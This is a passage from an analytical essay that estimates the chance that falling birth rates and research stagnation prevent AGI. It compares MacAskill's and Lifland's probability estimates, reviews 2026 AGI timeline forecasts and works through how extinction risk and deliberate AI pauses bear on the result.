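If AGI is never built, extinction is the more realistic reason, and a longer stagnation leaves more time for it. The table gives the chance that humanity dies out before a stagnation ends, for three assumed levels of risk. MacAskill's column uses the stagnation lengths in his example. Lifland's column assumes a 2 percent chance that the stagnation lasts ten thousand years, and that it otherwise lasts about 400.

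| Chance of extinction per century | MacAskill's example | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 percent | 8% | 5% |
| 5 percent | 19% | 20% |

The risk per century matters more than the disagreement about how long the stagnation would last. Geruso and Spears fear that the risk would rise as the population shrank, because a disaster that ten billion people would survive could wipe out a few million. But the population would take a long time to get that small. In their projections, births fall below 10 million a year in 2445 if fertility settles at 1.66, and in 2280 if it settles at 1.2. That many births can sustain several hundred million people, more than were alive worldwide when Rome was at its height.

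## How likely this route is

A shrinking population can prevent AGI only if research slows before anyone builds it. Estimates of this route's probability therefore depend more on AGI forecasts than on birth forecasts, and the best-documented dispute about stagnation is largely about AI.

### Thirty-five percent against five

In an endnote to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation this century at 35 percent. He gives 30 percent to growth speeding up, perhaps because of AI, 25 percent to growth continuing at 2 to 4 percent a year, and 10 percent to a catastrophe that kills billions.

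In 2022, Lifland called MacAskill's 35 percent "an extremely implausible overestimate" and gave 5 percent himself. He also collected forecasts from four other members of Samotsvety, a group that recruits forecasters mainly for their good scores. The five forecasts ranged from 1 to 10 percent and came to 5 percent when combined. But the members discuss AI risk with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

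MacAskill is very uncertain about his estimate. He writes that one could very reasonably hold very different views and that he would probably disagree with several of his figures by the time the book came out.

MacAskill's category is also vague. Growth that is "somewhat slower, tending towards stagnation" could describe a world economy that still grows by 1 percent a year in 2100. Discovery almost stopping is a much stronger condition, and he would presumably give that alone a probability below 35 percent.

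### How much of the gap is about AI

Lifland assumes that transformative AI would rule out stagnation. The chance of stagnation is then the product of two others:

P(stagnation) = P(no transformative AI by 2100) × P(stagnation, if there is none)

MacAskill doesn't state a probability for transformative AI, so Lifland infers one by adding MacAskill's 30 percent for faster growth and 3 percent for misaligned AI taking control. The total is 33 percent, which leaves 67 percent for a century without transformative AI. Lifland's own figure for such a century is 20 percent. The last two rows of the table combine one man's forecast for transformative AI with the other's view of what happens without it.

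| | No transformative AI by 2100 | Stagnation, if there is none | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 67% | 52% | 35% |
| Lifland | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Lifland on AI, MacAskill on the rest | 20% | 52% | 10% |
| MacAskill on AI, Lifland on the rest | 67% | 25% | 17% |

If MacAskill adopted only Lifland's AI forecast, his estimate would fall from 35 percent to 10 percent, closing 25 of the 30 percentage points between their estimates. If he adopted only Lifland's view of a world without transformative AI, the gap would shrink by 18 points.

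Lifland says that AI timelines do "about half of the work" in his scepticism. This fits the table, because his scepticism also covers how long a stagnation would last. His chance of no transformative AI is about 3.4 times lower than MacAskill's. His chance of stagnation in such a world is 2.1 times lower, and by his reckoning a stagnation would be 1.5 times shorter. Those last two differences multiply to 3.1, close to the 3.4 from AI.

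The two men's figures are not quite comparable, because MacAskill's 67 percent includes the 10 percent for catastrophe, whereas Lifland's forecast is conditional on no catastrophe coming first. Without catastrophes, MacAskill gives stagnation 35 points out of 60, or 58 percent, so they disagree slightly more about the world without transformative AI than the table shows.

Lifland gave several reasons for his 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. In a well-known report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 50 percent chance by 2100 even if developers needed as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have performed over all of evolution. Lifland treats that figure as a soft minimum. Holden Karnofsky, whom he considers more cautious than most specialists, gave about 67 percent, and Samotsvety's combined figure was 81 percent. Lifland thought he might settle anywhere between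 60 and 90 percent after more reflection. With his other estimate unchanged, that range implies a 2.5 to 10 percent chance of stagnation, still far below 35 percent.

### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill thanked Lifland for the criticism in a short comment but said he was too busy to answer it in full. He has since moved closer to Lifland's view on AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said "I've really changed my view on AI timelines" and that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, opens with the claim that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. In their summary of the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century of technological progress in ten years looks likely even on conservative assumptions.

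He gave the interviewer two main reasons. One is the quality of the evidence, since developers can now test AI directly on machine-learning research. The other is that AI investment is rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. That rise can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress.

The 35 percent figure is therefore no longer MacAskill's current view. If, for example, he now saw a 25 percent chance of a century without transformative AI, and kept his old view of what would happen in such a century, his estimate of the chance of stagnation would be 13 percent.

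### What forecasters expect in 2026

The least demanding of the 2026 forecasts concerns software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This happens when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland. Between January and April, Kokotajlo moved his median (the year by which he thinks the event is as likely as not) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, who in 2022 gave transformative AI only a 10 to 15 percent chance of arriving within ten years, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and both men moved their dates for it about a year and a half earlier.

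Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, publishes predictions of when two AI milestones will be reached. The easier one, "weakly general AI", requires a system to pass a modest set of tests, including an ordinary Turing test and school-leavers' mathematics. The harder one also requires a long Turing test with hostile judges and a robot that can assemble a model car. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal web page, the median forecasts in February were February 2028 for the easier milestone and July 2033 for the harder one. Metaculus's own list of questions for 26 July gave August 2028 for the easier milestone, six months later than in February, and October 2032 for the harder one, nine months earlier.

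The blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25 percent chance of being built by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause.

The most cautious group is an expert panel surveyed in April and May. Its strict definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 2047.

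The next table compares these medians with the two projected dates for peak world population, 2056 (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick) and 2084 (United Nations).

| Forecast | Median date | Years before 2056 | Years before 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | mid-2028 | 28 | 56 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | 28 | 56 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | mid-2030 | 26 | 54 |
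| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | 24 | 52 |
| Alexander, 90 percent of knowledge work | 2034 | 22 | 50 |
| Superforecasters, if before 2100 | 2047 | 9 | 37 |
| Expert panel, if before 2100 | 2050 | 6 | 34 |

Every median forecast for AGI falls before the population peaks on either projection, but the population argument depends on the half of each forecaster's probability that lies after the median. The panel's figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, another 40 percent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 percent later or never. On these figures, if AGI arrives at all, it is more likely than not to arrive when the population is near or past its peak.

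Small differences in wording can move these dates by years. Samotsvety's (2023) updated forecast dated AGI's arrival to the first system that could pass a Turing test against a top-5-percent human who could consult experts, while judges tried in good faith to identify the machine. A system could pass that test years before it outperformed most surgeons and lawyers at all their desk work.

It is unclear how much to trust any of these groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that all have shortened their timelines in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. *Futures of Intelligence* describes a retrospective analysis in which specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks from 2022 to 2025. Those underestimates are a good reason to think the panel's estimate of 2050 is too late, but a weaker reason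 to lower its 20 percent estimate for no AGI by 2100, which mostly reflects uncertainty about obstacles that current benchmarks might not reveal.

### The calculation with 2026 figures

The panel's estimate of a 20 percent chance of a century without transformative AI can replace the older estimates. If the chance of stagnation in such a century is between Lifland's 25 percent and MacAskill's 52 percent, the overall chance of stagnation from any cause is about 5 to 10 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other views of AI.

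| Chance of no AGI by 2100 | Stagnation, using Lifland's 25% | Stagnation, using MacAskill's 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 8% | 16% |
| 60% | 15% | 31% |

The panel's strict definition of AGI makes these results slightly too high. AI that outperformed most professionals in all but a few occupations would not meet that definition, but it could well be transformative and end any stagnation.

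### Why the two probabilities are linked

Multiplying the two estimates is valid only if the second one is for worlds where AGI has not been built. Those worlds differ from the average one. If AI researchers are still stuck in 2100, one likely reason is that new ideas are very hard to find, which would slow other fields too.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that ideas are generally hard to find. If they are, AGI has a 50 percent chance of not arriving by 2100, and a world without it has a 60 percent chance of stagnating. If ideas are easier to find, those chances fall to 7 percent and 15 percent.

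no AGI by 2100: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 20 percent

no AGI and stagnation: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.07 × 0.15 = 10 percent

Someone who ignored the link would average the 60 and 15 percent into 28.5 percent, multiply by 20 percent and get less than 6 percent. The correct answer is almost twice that, which suggests that the upper half of the 5 to 10 percent range is more plausible than the lower half.

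AGI might fail to arrive because governments banned it while other research continued normally. Its absence would then not be evidence of stagnation, which would weaken the argument.

### The part that population explains

The 5 to 10 percent covers stagnation from any cause that begins by 2100. Population decline has its main effect later, because research effort probably peaks only around 2080. Some of the remaining 10 to 15 percentage points in the panel's 20 percent must therefore cover stagnation that begins next century. If a third of them do, the total probability of stagnation is 10 to 13 percent.

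A falling population would be the decisive cause of only part of that. In Jones's model with β = 3, about six sevenths of the first century's slowdown happens even if the population stays constant. A hostile culture or bad government could also stop research even if there were plenty of people.

If population decline is decisive in a third of the stagnations that begin this century and two thirds of those that begin next century, when its effects are stronger, it accounts for about 5 points at each end of the range. These fractions are guesses, and halving both would halve the result.

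Most of those 5 percentage points still represent AGI being delayed rather than permanently prevented. With an extinction risk of 1 to 5 percent a century, humanity has a roughly 5 to 20 percent chance of dying out before the stagnation ends, so the probability that falling birth rates permanently prevent AGI is between 0.25 and 1 percent. Even this may be too high, because a stagnating world could still build AGI slowly if only a little more research were needed.

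### Reasons to give it more weight

Hanson is the best-known defender of much longer timelines, though his current position is unclear. In the comments on his 2026 Overcoming Bias post about pausing AI, a reader wrote that Hanson used to think AGI was decades if not centuries away and asked why he had changed his mind. The reply, apparently from Hanson, was "I said nothing about timescales here." Another reader asked whether he still thought AI would take about a century to surpass people at everything, but no answer appears in the comments.

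Hanson no longer holds the older view that AGI will take about a century, but someone who does might see a 60 percent chance that it won't arrive by 2100. The chance of stagnation would then be 15 to 31 percent. On this view, population decline is among the main threats to AGI ever being built.

The usual reason for such long timelines is what forecasters call the outside view. On this view, technology has progressed at a stable pace for a century, so anyone who claims to live just before a great break is probably wrong. MacAskill used to reason this way, but he told 80,000 Hours that he stopped after comparing the outside view's predictions since 2017 with those of people who reasoned from the details of each case. He found that the second group did better on COVID, solar power and AI. He made the comparison informally and wishes he had done it more carefully, so it is a modest reason to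 abandon an approach that he admits most superforecasters still use.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also move later. OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, but by the second half of the year forecasts were later than they had been before those models appeared (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

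Such swings matter little here, because moving a median from 2030 to 2033 and back hardly changes the chance that AGI still won't exist in 2100. Evidence of a lasting obstacle would change that chance, and Alexander lists some candidates: AI may not learn continuously on the job, the world may run short of computing power around 2028, or progress may be much harder at the top of the range of human ability than at the bottom.

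### A deliberate slowdown

Governments could delay AGI on purpose. Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop. He thinks a good pause could delay AGI by 20 to 50 years, though the world might not need that long. Adding that delay to his median of 2034 puts AGI between 2054 and 2084, almost exactly the interval between the two projected population peaks.

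His dates for AGI assume no pause. If every such pause began before AGI and lasted past 2045, the chance of AGI arriving after 2045 would rise from 25 percent to

0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100 = 55 percent

This is an upper limit, because some pauses would come too late to delay AGI. Alexander expects people to keep the ability to stop AI for about ten years after AGI, so a government could agree to a pause when AI can already do most knowledge work. The expert panel's 20 percent presumably already allows for pauses, so adding this estimate to the panel's figures would count them twice.

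A pause of this length would not by itself make population decline the deciding factor in whether AGI gets built. A pause from 2030 to 2080 would end around the time the number of researchers is most likely to peak. On the most pessimistic path, where the research share stays constant and fertility follows Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, the world would have about as many researchers in 2080 as today. Developers could then resume the build-up by drawing money and people from other fields. Chip factories would probably still be running, because people would keep using the AI they already had.

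The danger is greater if a pause never ends. In the comments on the same post, Hanson complained that societies have typically blocked big changes indefinitely, with nuclear energy as the classic case. A reader replied with a list of more than 270 reactors operating in five countries, using chatbot figures the reader hadn't checked. Hanson answered that the potential was vastly larger. Both have a point, since opposition kept nuclear power small in many countries but didn't stop it. Another reader noted that nuclear restrictions were regional, so countries that held back could see what others gained. A worldwide pause on AI would leave no such example, which might make it harder to end.

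If a ban lasted well into the next century, the two causes would reinforce each other. The number of researchers would be falling, older voters would want money for pensions, and a generation with no memory of rapid AI progress would have to vote to restart it. Other disasters would also have more time to happen. For a 30-year pause, Alexander gives what he calls "fake numbers" of 5 percent each for self-destruction through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. At that rate, the combined risk over a century would be about 40 percent, much more than any plausible effect of birth rates.

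### Entering it in a forecast

A forecaster who gives probabilities for AGI's date should treat the population argument mainly as a reason to put more probability on very late dates. The table illustrates this with the expert panel's figures up to 2100 and the 5 points calculated above. The split after 2100 is a guess.

| When AGI arrives | Ignoring population decline | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
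| By 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 40% | 40% |
| 2101 to 2200 | 14% | 10% |
| After 2200 | 4% | 7.5% |
| Never | 2% | 2.5% |

One of the 5 percentage points stays in the next century, because some stagnating worlds would still build AGI by then. Another 3.5 move to later centuries, and half a point moves to "never". The chance of AGI after 2200 nearly doubles, while the median stays somewhere in the 2060s. The average date moves about twelve years later, because 3.5 points shift from around 2150 to around 2500. Such a large change from a small shift in probability is a reason to be wary of averages in this subject.

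The rows before 2100 should stay the same for almost everyone, since the number of researchers will be at or near its peak for most of that time. Someone who gives AGI a 90 percent chance by 2100 should cut the adjustment by about half. Someone who expects a long worldwide ban should first move probability out of the early rows and then make the adjustment larger.

Many forecasters already allow for surprises. Alexander puts 25 percent on dates after 2045, partly because of "residual uncertainty" that he may be fundamentally wrong. A forecaster who does this should check whether that probability already includes stagnation before adding more for it.
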